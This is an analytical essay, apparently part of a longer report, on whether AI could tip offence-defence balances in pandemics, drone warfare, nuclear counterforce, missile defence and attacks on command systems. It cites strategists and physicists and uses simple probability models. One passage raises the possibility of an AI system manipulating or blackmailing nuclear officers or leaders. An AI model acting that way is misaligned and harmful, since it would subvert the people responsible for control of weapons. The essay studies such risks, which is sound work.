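The table applies this to two waiting times for a vaccine. The 100-day figure is the target that CEPI, an international vaccine fund, has set for future pandemics. For Covid-19, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December.

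| Infections double every | Infected when a vaccine arrives on day 50 | Infected when a vaccine arrives on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | about 580,000 | over 3 billion |
| 10 days | 3,200 | about 100,000 |
| 20 days | about 570 | 3,200 |

The formula overstates the largest figure because an epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect. A vaccine also takes more weeks to reach everyone. The comparison still shows that slowing the spread can do more good than halving the wait for a vaccine. AI might shorten that wait, but designing the Covid vaccines took days, while testing and manufacturing them took most of a year.

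Air filtering slows the spread of an airborne disease even before anyone has identified it, but it does nothing against diseases that spread in other ways. If each case would otherwise infect 2.5 other people, blocking 60 percent of transmission stops the growth. If each would infect five, it takes 80 percent. Filters that stop 40 percent of transmission and masks that stop 35 percent of the rest would together block 61 percent, which is just enough for the first disease and far too little for the second. Vitalik Buterin's case for building defensive technology early depends partly on measures of this kind.

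Biological weapons suit a government less well than a small group that wants mass death. James Fearon, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), worries slightly more about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states. A state has to keep its own population from falling ill, and it may face retaliation in kind. He writes that if everyone could design and release a deadly infection, more than one of eight billion people would try. He adds that producing and delivering an agent on a large scale brings new difficulties and is easier to detect, though an agent that spreads by itself could remove much of that protection.

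A government that could secretly protect its own people in advance would have less reason for restraint, because it would no longer fear the disease. The same is true of one that expected nobody to trace the release and so did not fear punishment. In the earlier inequality, hiding the source lowers r, the chance of retaliation, even if the victim's nuclear forces are intact. Rival powers would therefore gain a lot from being able to trace outbreaks to their source.

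### Conventional war: crossing open ground

To take territory, an army must find and suppress the defenders, cross the ground they cover, and then hold it. The defender has to see the attackers and hit them before they arrive. AI can help either side improve its sensors, choose targets faster and guide more weapons at once.

Fearon guesses that the net effect would favour defence once more than one state had such AI. Attackers have to expose themselves by moving, and he sees no reason why better surveillance and targeting would help the fire that covers their advance more than the fire aimed at them. Defenders could also use more sophisticated mines. He adds that cyber intrusion might make any complicated military operation feel riskier, since commanders would not know whether an enemy had tampered with their systems. If both sides worried about this to a similar degree, it would make peace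 slightly more likely.

The war in Ukraine mostly supports him. Small drones from both armies watch and strike vehicles for miles on either side of the front, so troops often advance on foot in small groups. Russia has the larger army but took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Minefields, artillery and shortages of infantry also slow the fighting, so it is hard to isolate the effect of drones.

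Azerbaijan's successful attack in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 suggests that drones can also favour the attacker. Fearon counts Azerbaijan's victory, along with Ukraine's resistance, as a case in which an early adopter of drones gained an advantage. Azerbaijan's Armenian opponents had no comparable drone force and poor defences against one. Two wars are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that drones favour the defender when both sides have large numbers of them, and favour whichever side has them when only one does.

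Fearon's argument also applies to any side that has to move its forces, and that is not always the aggressor. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese troops would have to cross the strait, but American ships and aircraft would have to cross the Pacific to help Taiwan. He warns that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early in an attack. He proposes dispersing and hiding those forces, as nuclear states do with their missiles.

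A stronger objection to the defender's advantage comes from massed drones, which can cross open ground without risking a crew. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a rule for battles in which every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. If A attackers meet D equally capable defenders and both fight to the end, the larger side has this many left:

√(A² − D²), when A is greater than D

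Suppose a defender has 3,000 drones in three groups of 1,000 along a border, and an attacker with 3,000 drones sends them all against one group at a time. The attacker has about 2,830 left after the first battle, 2,650 after the second and 2,450 after the third. It has destroyed 3,000 drones and lost about 550. If the defender sees the attack forming and gathers all its drones in time, the two forces destroy each other completely. Real battles follow the rule only loosely, but it shows why warning matters so much. Better surveillance usually helps here too, unless the attacker can disable it first.

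Massed drones can also wear down a country without taking any of its land. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine, whose air force claimed to have stopped more than nine in ten. If those defences could stop no more than 740 in a night, an attack ten times as large would get more than 7,200 through. Whether that happens depends on how fast each side can build drones and defences. Ukraine now uses cheap drones to shoot down other drones, which brings the defender's costs closer to the attacker's.

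Fearon expects AI to have its largest military effect by making some state's arms industry far more productive. This fits with the importance of numbers in drone warfare. He does not think even an overwhelming advantage in arms production would allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed one. The advantage would matter most against states without nuclear weapons, and in conflicts over territory that neither side would risk a nuclear war to keep.

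### What carries over to superintelligence

Today's tests mostly pit new AI against defences that people built, so they show what happens when attackers gain an ability before defenders have adjusted. In a world of several superintelligent powers, AI systems would also write the software, watch the networks and repair them, and no published test comes close to reproducing those conditions. AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges, which would make later results more informative. Fearon observes that a leap in the ability to carry out cyberattacks implies a leap in the ability to find and disable intrusions, so the net effect is unclear when both sides have both abilities.

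The parts of these results that depend on human slowness are therefore the least likely to last. Patching a flaw takes two weeks because maintainers are overworked. A superintelligent defender might find a flaw, fix it and test the fix within minutes, and any given program contains a limited number of flaws. So defence has a better chance of eventually winning in cyber than in the other domains, provided that owners replace old equipment that nobody can update. Until then, attackers can use the new flaws that each new model finds.

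A defender can finish repairing a program, but it cannot redesign the human body in the same way, and a superintelligent attacker could keep looking for a disease that existing vaccines do not stop. The most durable protections work against many diseases at once, such as filtered air and good protective equipment. These are physical objects, so a country has to make and install them before an outbreak.

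Fearon's reasoning about open ground should hold even after large improvements in intelligence, because defenders can still detect movement. But it assumes that the attacker's weapons are similar enough to present ones for the defender to recognise and reach them. Very small machines, weapons in orbit, or drones built in secret and smuggled close to their targets would weaken that assumption. Ukraine already used smuggled drones to attack Russian bombers in 2025.

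## Whether AI could find and destroy every nuclear weapon of a rival

A power that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to find every silo, mobile launcher, bomber and submarine and destroy them almost at once. The rival could retaliate with any weapon the attacker missed or reached too late. Russia, for example, can launch its silo missiles within minutes. Silos and bases are in known places, so the attacker has to hit them accurately and in time. Mobile launchers and submarines are more fragile, but the attacker has to find them first.

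### Hitting a silo

A silo survives a nuclear explosion that happens far enough away. The lethal radius, LR, is the distance within which the explosion destroys it. Warheads do not land exactly where their owners aim them, and engineers measure the aiming error by the distance within which half of them land, the "circular error probable" or CEP. The chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

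If a warhead's lethal radius equals its aiming error, it has a one-half chance of destroying the silo. According to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving the aiming error helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Building a stronger silo shrinks the lethal radius, so the attacker needs a more accurate or more powerful warhead to have the same chance of destroying it.

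| Lethal radius ÷ aiming error | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Chance if the silo is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Stronger silos help against inaccurate missiles but do little against very accurate ones. The laboratory puts the turning point at an aiming error of about 150 feet.

Missiles have become much more accurate since the Cold War. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that this accuracy and better sensors were making disarming strikes possible again. According to their summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, published by *International Security*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. In the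 formula, this means the ratio of lethal radius to aiming error rose from about 0.4 to 1.8.

Lieber and Press attribute the vulnerability of silos to better missile guidance and more precise knowledge of the launching submarine's position. The physicist Theodore Postol (2017) points to a new fuze, which detonates a warhead above the silo when it would otherwise overshoot and land too far away. He says the fuze made many more warheads able to destroy silos, although the missiles had become no more accurate. On either account, silos were already vulnerable before modern AI, so AI can add little to the threat.

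As well as discussing accuracy, Lieber and Press warned that arms cuts were leaving attackers with fewer targets. Lieber and Press (2016) had earlier explained that disarming strikes became impossible by the mid-1960s partly because each superpower had so many weapons of so many kinds. The number of targets has since begun to rise again. China has built about 340 silos, and Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected its deliverable warheads to double from about 350 within a few years.

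The attacker's supply of warheads could grow too, now that New START has expired. The American think tank NIPP (2025) estimated that without the treaty the United States could raise the number of warheads on its long-range missiles from about 1,360 to about 2,626.

### Nearly all is not all

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, each silo has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker needs about a 99.99 percent chance for each silo.

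| Warheads aimed at each silo | Chance of destroying one silo | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 340 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 2 | 99% | 37% | 3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | 71% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

Targeting each of China's silos with four warheads would take about 1,360 warheads, as many as American long-range missiles carry today, and would still leave about a 3 percent chance that at least one silo survived. In the peacetime example in the first section, an attack was worthwhile only if the chance of devastating retaliation was below 0.8 percent. The risk from the silos is above that threshold, even without counting China's missile trucks, bombers and submarines.

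The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that warheads fail independently of one another. A programming error could send every missile slightly off target, or a timing mistake could give the victim an extra ten minutes. If there is a 5 percent chance of a shared fault that spoils the whole attack, the chance of total success can't exceed 95 percent, however many warheads the attacker adds.

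An attacker is more likely to find every weapon if one breakthrough works against all of them. Suppose 100 hidden launchers depend on the same kind of camouflage, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of having learned to see through it. The attacker then has a 99 percent chance of finding all 100, and a 1 percent chance of finding none. If each launcher instead had an independent 99 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding them all would be only 37 percent, and usually one or a few would escape. The average number that escape is one in both cases.

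Mixed forces, such as missiles on both submarines and trucks, partly protect a country against a breakthrough in detection. A new way of hearing submarines does not help find missile trucks, so the attacker needs several breakthroughs at once. AI weakens this protection somewhat because the same research effort could improve the search for both, though it would still have to overcome different physical obstacles in each case.

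### Looking for submarines

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a search for submarines might have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. He thinks AI's most plausible contribution would be to combine faint signs from many kinds of sensor, each with its own physical limit.

**Sound** travels further underwater than other signs of a submarine. Navies listen for submarines with arrays of underwater microphones, and linking more microphones helps because the boat's sound adds up across the array while random noise partly cancels. But seawater distorts sound over long distances, shipping is making the oceans noisier, and modern boats are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, and the French navy at first thought its boat had hit a shipping container. Better software can pick out fainter sounds, but it cannot recover a sound that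 is below the noise at every microphone.

Radar satellites can look for a submerged submarine only by its traces on the surface, such as the slight wake it makes as it moves. The submarine can weaken this wake by going deeper or slower, and wind and waves help to hide it.

**Laser satellites** could detect submarines at greater depths than radar can, because blue-green light passes through seawater much better, though clouds block it. If the water removes 5 percent of the beam in each metre, at most about one part in 28,000 of the light would return to the surface from a submarine 100 metres down, and about one part in 800 million from 200 metres. A stronger laser or a better detector would gain some depth, but each further gain requires a much larger improvement than the last.

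Magnetic sensors can detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance is an eighth as strong at twice the distance, so the sensor has to pass close to the submarine.

Undersea drones could carry sensors closer to submarines, but searching the open ocean would take a great many. The number of overlapping circles needed to cover an area is about 1.2 times the area divided by the area of one circle. If submarines might be anywhere in 50 million square kilometres, the attacker needs about 760,000 drones that can each detect them within 5 kilometres, or about 7,600 that can detect them within 50 kilometres. A breakthrough in detection would therefore matter much more than cheaper drones. Winter-Levy adds that most undersea drones have short endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away, and that a rival could sabotage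 any that enter its waters.

An attacker might avoid most of the search for missile submarines by following each one from its port. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that most nuclear weapons sit at known bases in peacetime, so an attacker who struck without warning would need to locate only a handful of submarines at sea. Lieber and Press say that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War.

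Winter-Levy attributes that success to noisy Soviet boats and to the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain that they had to pass through. He says that even then it never came close to allowing a disarming strike. Russia and China now tend to keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them. They could also play recordings of submarines to mislead listeners, or send more boats to sea. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, reports a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow.

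American submarines are probably the hardest to find, since they leave port straight into open ocean. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think these boats were becoming vulnerable. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

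Such forecasts are much better evidence about improved versions of known sensors than about a method that a superintelligence might invent. Winter-Levy sets such methods aside because nobody can analyse them in advance. Any method would still need a signal that gets from the submarine to a sensor, but a new one might use a signal that nobody now thinks to look for. Britain, with only one submarine at sea, would be in the most danger.

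### Looking for mobile launchers

Missiles carried on trucks are easier to see than submarines, but they can still be hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles even though it controlled the air. Satellites with cameras need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but neither kind can see into a tunnel. A satellite in low orbit also passes over any one place in minutes, so watching a place continuously takes many satellites.

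AI is already useful for finding nuclear weapons, because governments collect far more images and radio signals than their analysts can study. Winter-Levy notes that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives rivals good pictures for training software. He adds that a country's rivals might not notice an advance of this kind. A government could secretly get better at analysing the pictures it already had, whereas a network of sensors across the ocean would be hard to hide.

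Finding a truck-mounted missile launcher is not enough to destroy it, because the truck can drive away while the attacking missile is in flight. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports a model of this problem from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the model, with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three of the most powerful American submarine warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one launcher, even if it knew the launcher's exact position at the moment of firing.

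The area where the truck might be grows with the square of the time between its last sighting and the warheads' arrival. If that time is thirty minutes instead of ten, the attacker needs roughly nine times as many warheads, or 27 per launcher instead of three. For China's 130 or so mobile launchers, the total rises from about 390 warheads to about 3,500, which is more than NIPP thinks the United States could load on all its missiles. The defender can also quadruple the area by doubling the truck's speed.

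If the attacker has completely lost track of the truck-mounted launchers, it has to bombard everywhere they might be. The Johns Hopkins laboratory calculated that doing this to hypothetical American launchers spread over 64,000 square kilometres would take between 10,000 and 45,000 warheads.

This assumes that the trucks are on the road. According to Pimpale, Russia and China usually keep them in garrisons in peacetime, which makes them fixed targets. The laboratory tried to estimate how many launchers would escape if they drove off as 1,000 warheads approached, and concluded that survival could be "anywhere from zero to outstanding", depending mainly on how much warning they had, how fast they could move and how strongly they were built. A government that feared a surprise attack could keep some launchers permanently dispersed, but this would cost more and put more nuclear weapons at risk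 of accidents.

### Decoys and false alarms

Suppose that a country has 130 launchers among 100,000 other heavy vehicles, and that an AI system misjudges one vehicle in a hundred. The system finds about 129 of the launchers but also flags about 1,000 ordinary trucks. The attacker must strike all the flagged vehicles or accept that some real launchers will survive. Looking again could rule out most of the false alarms, because the system is unlikely to misjudge an ordinary truck twice, but it would misjudge a good decoy every time.

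Decoys can be cheap. Lalwani mentions vehicles built to look and move like launchers. The Johns Hopkins laboratory describes a "shell game", in which a country builds more shelters than its enemy has warheads and puts a missile or a decoy in each. The laboratory dismissed the idea for the United States partly because New START would have counted every shelter as a launcher. That objection ended with the treaty, but the plan still fails if the enemy learns which shelters hold missiles.

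Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon reports the argument, combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be a problem no computer can solve, because too much information is missing and there are too many possibilities to check. For example, if two sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, there are about 3.6 million ways to match up their reports. With twenty vehicles, there are more than two billion billion.

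The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sensors' detections without checking every possibility. With three or more sensors, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, but approximate methods often do well. But a defender can create hard cases by bunching vehicles together and mixing in decoys. Winter-Levy hesitates to go as far as Geist. Missing information is a stronger obstacle, because pictures of a closed tunnel don't show what is inside, however intelligent the system analysing them.

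Geist and Lohn's paper drew on workshops that RAND held in 2017 with experts in nuclear weapons and in AI. One group, made up mostly of nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI systems that generate convincing fakes, disagreed because it thought states could trick the tracking software, for instance with small changes to what its sensors detected. AI has improved greatly since then, but so has the production of fakes. An attacker would also have to guess which tricks the defender was saving for a war.

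### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Fearon's main objection is that thousands of steps in the operation would have to go right, from the sensors to the missiles to the people doing whatever was not automated, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. He therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The reliability of the estimate matters as much as the estimate itself, because a leader told that the plan had a 99.9 percent chance of working would also have to ask how anyone could know that.

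The objection applies less to finding weapons than to destroying them. An attacker could track launchers for years, predict where each would be the next day and check the prediction against new pictures. It could do the same with submarines, and it could test its missiles separately. But it could not rehearse the full attack, in which everything would happen within the same half hour against an enemy that had started to react.

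The attacker would also need a complete list of targets. Fearon points out that a worried state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, in distant orbits or even inside the rival's own country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean. Outside estimates of China's arsenal are uncertain by scores of warheads, and a plan that destroyed every known target would still fail if the list was missing some weapons. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located all of China's weapons would believe it, and whether he would then risk American cities on it.

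These objections are strongest in peacetime, since a government that already expects nuclear war may accept much worse odds.

### Whether an attacker needs to destroy everything

American strategists disagree about whether a partly successful strike would be of any use. Winter-Levy says that most academics think not, because the surviving weapons would still cause a catastrophe. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, about 180 would remain. The rival view, "damage limitation", has long been official American policy. Its supporters think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable.

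On the second view, AI could weaken deterrence without destroying every weapon, but it would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level that a leader might accept, perhaps with missile defences to stop some of the surviving weapons. Pimpale's case depends on such defences, and on the hope that AI would make them and the necessary satellites affordable. Better sensors would not settle how much damage a leader would accept, which is a political question.

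Geist and Lohn warn that a tracking system can be destabilising even if it does not work. A rival that believes it works may build more weapons, let lower-ranking officers launch them or feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. They add that a nearly effective system may be more dangerous than an effective one, because it would give the rival good reason to fear for its weapons while leaving it enough to cause a catastrophe.

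Geist and Lohn's paper did not address superintelligence, which they expected either to save humanity or to destroy it, making nuclear strategy a minor matter. With several superintelligent powers, though, each would still have to guess what the others' systems could do, and a rival's software would be almost impossible to inspect from outside. The remedy Geist and Lohn propose applies to weapons, which are easier to see. Because an attack on mobile launchers works best from close range, states could agree not to base missiles suited to such an attack within a certain distance of the launchers, and check that the others were complying.

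## Whether AI could stop retaliation through missile defence or attacks on command systems

An attacker that could not destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons might still try to stop the remaining ones from reaching their targets. It could shoot down missiles after launch or keep the launch order from reaching the rival's forces. Either would lower r, the chance of devastating retaliation, and the attacker could combine both with a first strike.

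### Three chances to stop a missile

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into three phases.

During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, a missile's engines burn and give off a bright plume. All its warheads are still on board, so one hit can stop them all. But the interceptor has to be close, and Russia and China can launch from deep inside their own territory.

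In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives a defender time, and America's main defence against long-range missiles, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, operates in this phase. Space has no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon travels exactly like a heavy warhead. A missile can release decoys along with its warheads, or disguise the warheads to look like decoys. AI could use faint differences to tell the objects apart better than present software does, but only if the other side has not removed those differences.

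Air slows the light decoys when they re-enter the atmosphere, which exposes the real warheads. By then less than a minute remains before impact, and an interceptor can protect only the area close to it, so a country would need separate defences for every city it wanted to save.

The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years. The physicists conclude that no system so far has proved effective against realistic intercontinental threats, and they expect little improvement within 15 years, even against North Korea. Advanced AI could make that forecast wrong by accelerating engineering, so their findings about speed and distance are more useful here.

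### How much gets through

If one submarine survived a first strike and launched 80 warheads, a defence that stopped 90 percent of them would still let eight through. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people.

| Share of warheads the defence stops | Average number that land, out of 80 | Chance that none lands |
|---|---|---|
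| 90% | 8 | 0.02% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.99% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

If one warhead counts as devastating, the risk falls below the 0.8 percent limit from the first section's peacetime example only in the last row, where it is slightly below.

The success of defences against ordinary rockets is a poor guide to whether missile defence could stop nuclear retaliation. Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the short-range rockets it engages, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*. That saves many lives when each rocket carries a small conventional charge, but if a defence stopped the same share of nuclear warheads, the rest would leave a country in ruins.

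A defender can fire several interceptors at each warhead. Pimpale gives current American interceptors a 55 percent chance of success. If they missed independently, 12 per warhead would meet the 99.99 percent standard, and stopping one submarine's warheads would take 960 interceptors. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others.

Missile defence is much more useful after a first strike that has destroyed most of the enemy's force. If a strike left 18 of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, a defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one would have an 83 percent chance of stopping all 18. But warheads tend to survive in groups, since a strike that missed a single submarine could leave 80 or more.

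### Interceptors in orbit

Satellites can pass over countries that ships and aircraft cannot approach, so boost-phase defence against large powers would probably have to work from orbit. Most of the satellites would be in the wrong place at any moment. An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres per second for 120 seconds covers 480 kilometres, so it can reach targets over only about one seven-hundredth of the Earth's surface. Roughly, the number a defender needs is proportional to

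1 ÷ (v × (b − d))²

where v is the interceptor's speed, b is the number of seconds the missile burns, and d is the delay before the interceptor sets off. Halving the available time quadruples the number of interceptors.

The American Physical Society calculated that North Korea's liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and its solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for about 170.

| Missiles launched almost together | Interceptors in orbit if they fire with no time to decide | Interceptors if people have 30 seconds to decide |
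|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuel | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuel | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuel | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuel | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuel | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the system leaves Alaska and the northernmost cities of the other states undefended.

AI could help missile defence by shortening the delay before interceptors are launched. Against ten solid-fuel missiles, removing the 30 seconds allowed for a decision reduces the number of interceptors needed by 20,000. But *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) points out that this would leave nobody time to decide whether to fire, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. The paper finds that covering China's silo fields would take at least several thousand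 interceptors under the most favourable assumptions, and tens of thousands under less generous ones. About a fifth would fall out of orbit or fail each year and need replacing.

The attacker controls b, the burn time. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that a missile only 5 percent heavier could burn out in 100 seconds. If China's missiles now burn for about 190 seconds and interceptors take 45 seconds to launch, that change would multiply the number of interceptors required by seven. Faster interceptors would reduce that number somewhat, but they would be heavier because they need more fuel to accelerate. Stein and colleagues also cite an estimate that an interceptor with a speed of 9.9 kilometres per second would weigh nearly 20 tons.

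Lasers would avoid the problem of reaching a missile in time because light arrives almost at once. According to an American Physical Society panel, a well-focused three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile from up to about 300 kilometres away by staying on it for 5 to 20 seconds. Some American destroyers carry 60-kilowatt lasers, which are a fiftieth as powerful. The panel reports wide agreement that lasers able to disable missiles this way are more than 15 years away. If AI made them available sooner, each could attack several missiles in turn, which would hurt the side launching the missiles far more than better interceptor rockets would.

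### Golden Dome and the price of a shield

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, expects to spend about $185 billion through 2035, and Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect and upgrade existing weapons to deter a surprise attack on American leaders or a limited attack by a state such as North Korea. The second stage, due in 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet.

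Golden Dome's funding is uncertain. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for the coming year through a disputed spending bill and only about $400 million through its ordinary budget. The programme's deputy director said in November that work was continuing with money already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. The Insider (2026), a Russian news site relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and several other firms from parts of the contest to develop them. It adds that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have doubts about the cost and the need.

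The Pentagon has not published the design of its system, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) prices one that would meet the goals of Trump's order. That system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60 percent. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the 7,800 orbital interceptors could engage only ten targets at once. Without them, the total would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), which also quotes Guetlein as saying that the interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable.

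Pimpale thinks AI could make about 100,000 interceptors in orbit affordable for a superpower. Based on CBO's figures, each interceptor would cost about $90 million over 20 years, including its replacements, so 100,000 would cost about $9 trillion. The price would have to fall roughly tenfold or more to be affordable. Highly automated factories and cheap launches might achieve this, and launch already appears to be much cheaper than it was, judging by the American Physical Society's figures.

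On the physicists' assumptions, 100,000 interceptors could cover about 60 solid-fuel missiles launched together from one place if they were fired immediately, or about 28 if the decision to fire took 30 seconds. China's densest silo field has 110 silos, although its missiles probably burn somewhat longer than North Korea's, which would give the interceptors more time. The shield could not stop a full Chinese launch, but it could in principle cover a single surviving submarine with 20 missiles. If it stopped 90 percent of them and each missile carried four warheads, two missiles carrying eight warheads in total would still get through.

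Nobody could build such a shield in secret. The American Physical Society observes that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but rivals begin to react at once. The interceptors could also destroy satellites, including those a rival uses to detect missile launches and pass on orders, so deploying them in large numbers would threaten the rival's command systems.

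### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

Nuclear command and control is the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. An attack on the sensors might leave a government unaware of a nuclear strike until the first explosions. Crews would receive no orders if communications failed, and there might be nobody with the authority to give orders if the leaders were killed.

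All of this delays retaliation but leaves the weapons intact. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that disabling command systems would work only temporarily unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government. Technicians would repair the links, a successor would take over, and the crews would still be in place.

How much the delay helps the attacker depends on how quickly it can destroy the remaining weapons. Half an hour could be enough to destroy silos, but hidden weapons take longer. If an attacker could find and destroy half of the remaining mobile launchers every six hours, a one-day delay would let it reduce China's 130 or so to about eight. Submarines can stay at sea for weeks, so the delay would have to last until the attacker had found them too.

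Redundancy makes it hard to cut a government off from its forces, even briefly. Suppose a government can reach its submarines through five separate channels, such as ground transmitters, satellites and radio aircraft. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of disabling each channel would have only a 59 percent chance of disabling all five. To raise that to 99 percent, it would need about a 99.8 percent chance against each. Redundancy protects much less if the channels share software or equipment, because one flaw could then disable several of them.

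Fearon's main answer to cyberattack is air-gapping, which means keeping a computer system physically separate from outside networks. Governments already do this with much of their nuclear command equipment, and he recommends doing it more rigorously. Some parts must still use radio, since a submarine has no cable to its headquarters. For these he suggests combining strong encryption with random codes, printed on paper and given to the sender and receiver in advance.

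An air gap does not isolate the people who maintain the equipment. The Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant that was not connected to the internet. Fearon also asks what would happen if an AI system could manipulate or blackmail the officers, or the leaders themselves. He says he has no good answer, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

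The defender has some advantages. Its command network is small compared with the internet, and one organisation controls it, so AI may well help the defender to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them. An attacker who had found a flaw would have to trust that it still worked when the attack came, because a full test would reveal it to the defender. The defender might have replaced the equipment a week earlier without knowing about the flaw.

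### Retaliating without orders from the top

A government can also arrange for its forces to retaliate when nobody is left to command them. British prime ministers write a sealed letter to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Under such arrangements, which strategists call pre-delegation, an attacker gains much less by killing the leaders.

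They also give more people the ability to start a nuclear war. Suppose a state gave this authority to 13 submarine commanders, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of using it wrongly. The chance of at least one such launch in 50 years would be about 6 percent. Governments can lower the risk by requiring several officers to agree, or by delegating authority only during a crisis, but an attack without warning might come before they had delegated it.

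The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system named Perimeter, which Western writers call the "dead hand". According to former Soviet officers, leaders were meant to switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to retaliate. They would launch rockets that flew over the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. Outsiders cannot check how it works now or whether people still make the final decision.

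Perimeter can make a crisis safer, because leaders who trust it don't have to fire on an uncertain warning. But it deters only rivals who know about it, and Moscow kept it secret for years. AI-enabled cyberattacks would add a danger that its designers did not face, because an intruder who cut communications, perhaps only to spy or cause confusion, would meet one of the conditions for launch.

### Other ways to deliver a bomb

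Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence would not end nuclear deterrence, because a worried state could deliver its weapons in other ways. These alternatives differ in how soon a state could have them and in their risks.

| Response | How soon | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys on existing missiles | Probably a few years at most | Little |
| More warheads on existing missiles | Hours to several years | A faster arms race |
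| Faster-burning missiles | Many years, since they are new missiles | Little |
| Gliding warheads that change course | Russia already has some | Less warning of where they will land |
| Nuclear-powered undersea vehicles | Russia has needed more than ten years | Loss of contact, reactor accidents |
| Nuclear devices hidden in a rival's country | Perhaps soon, with existing weapons | Theft, discovery, unauthorised use |
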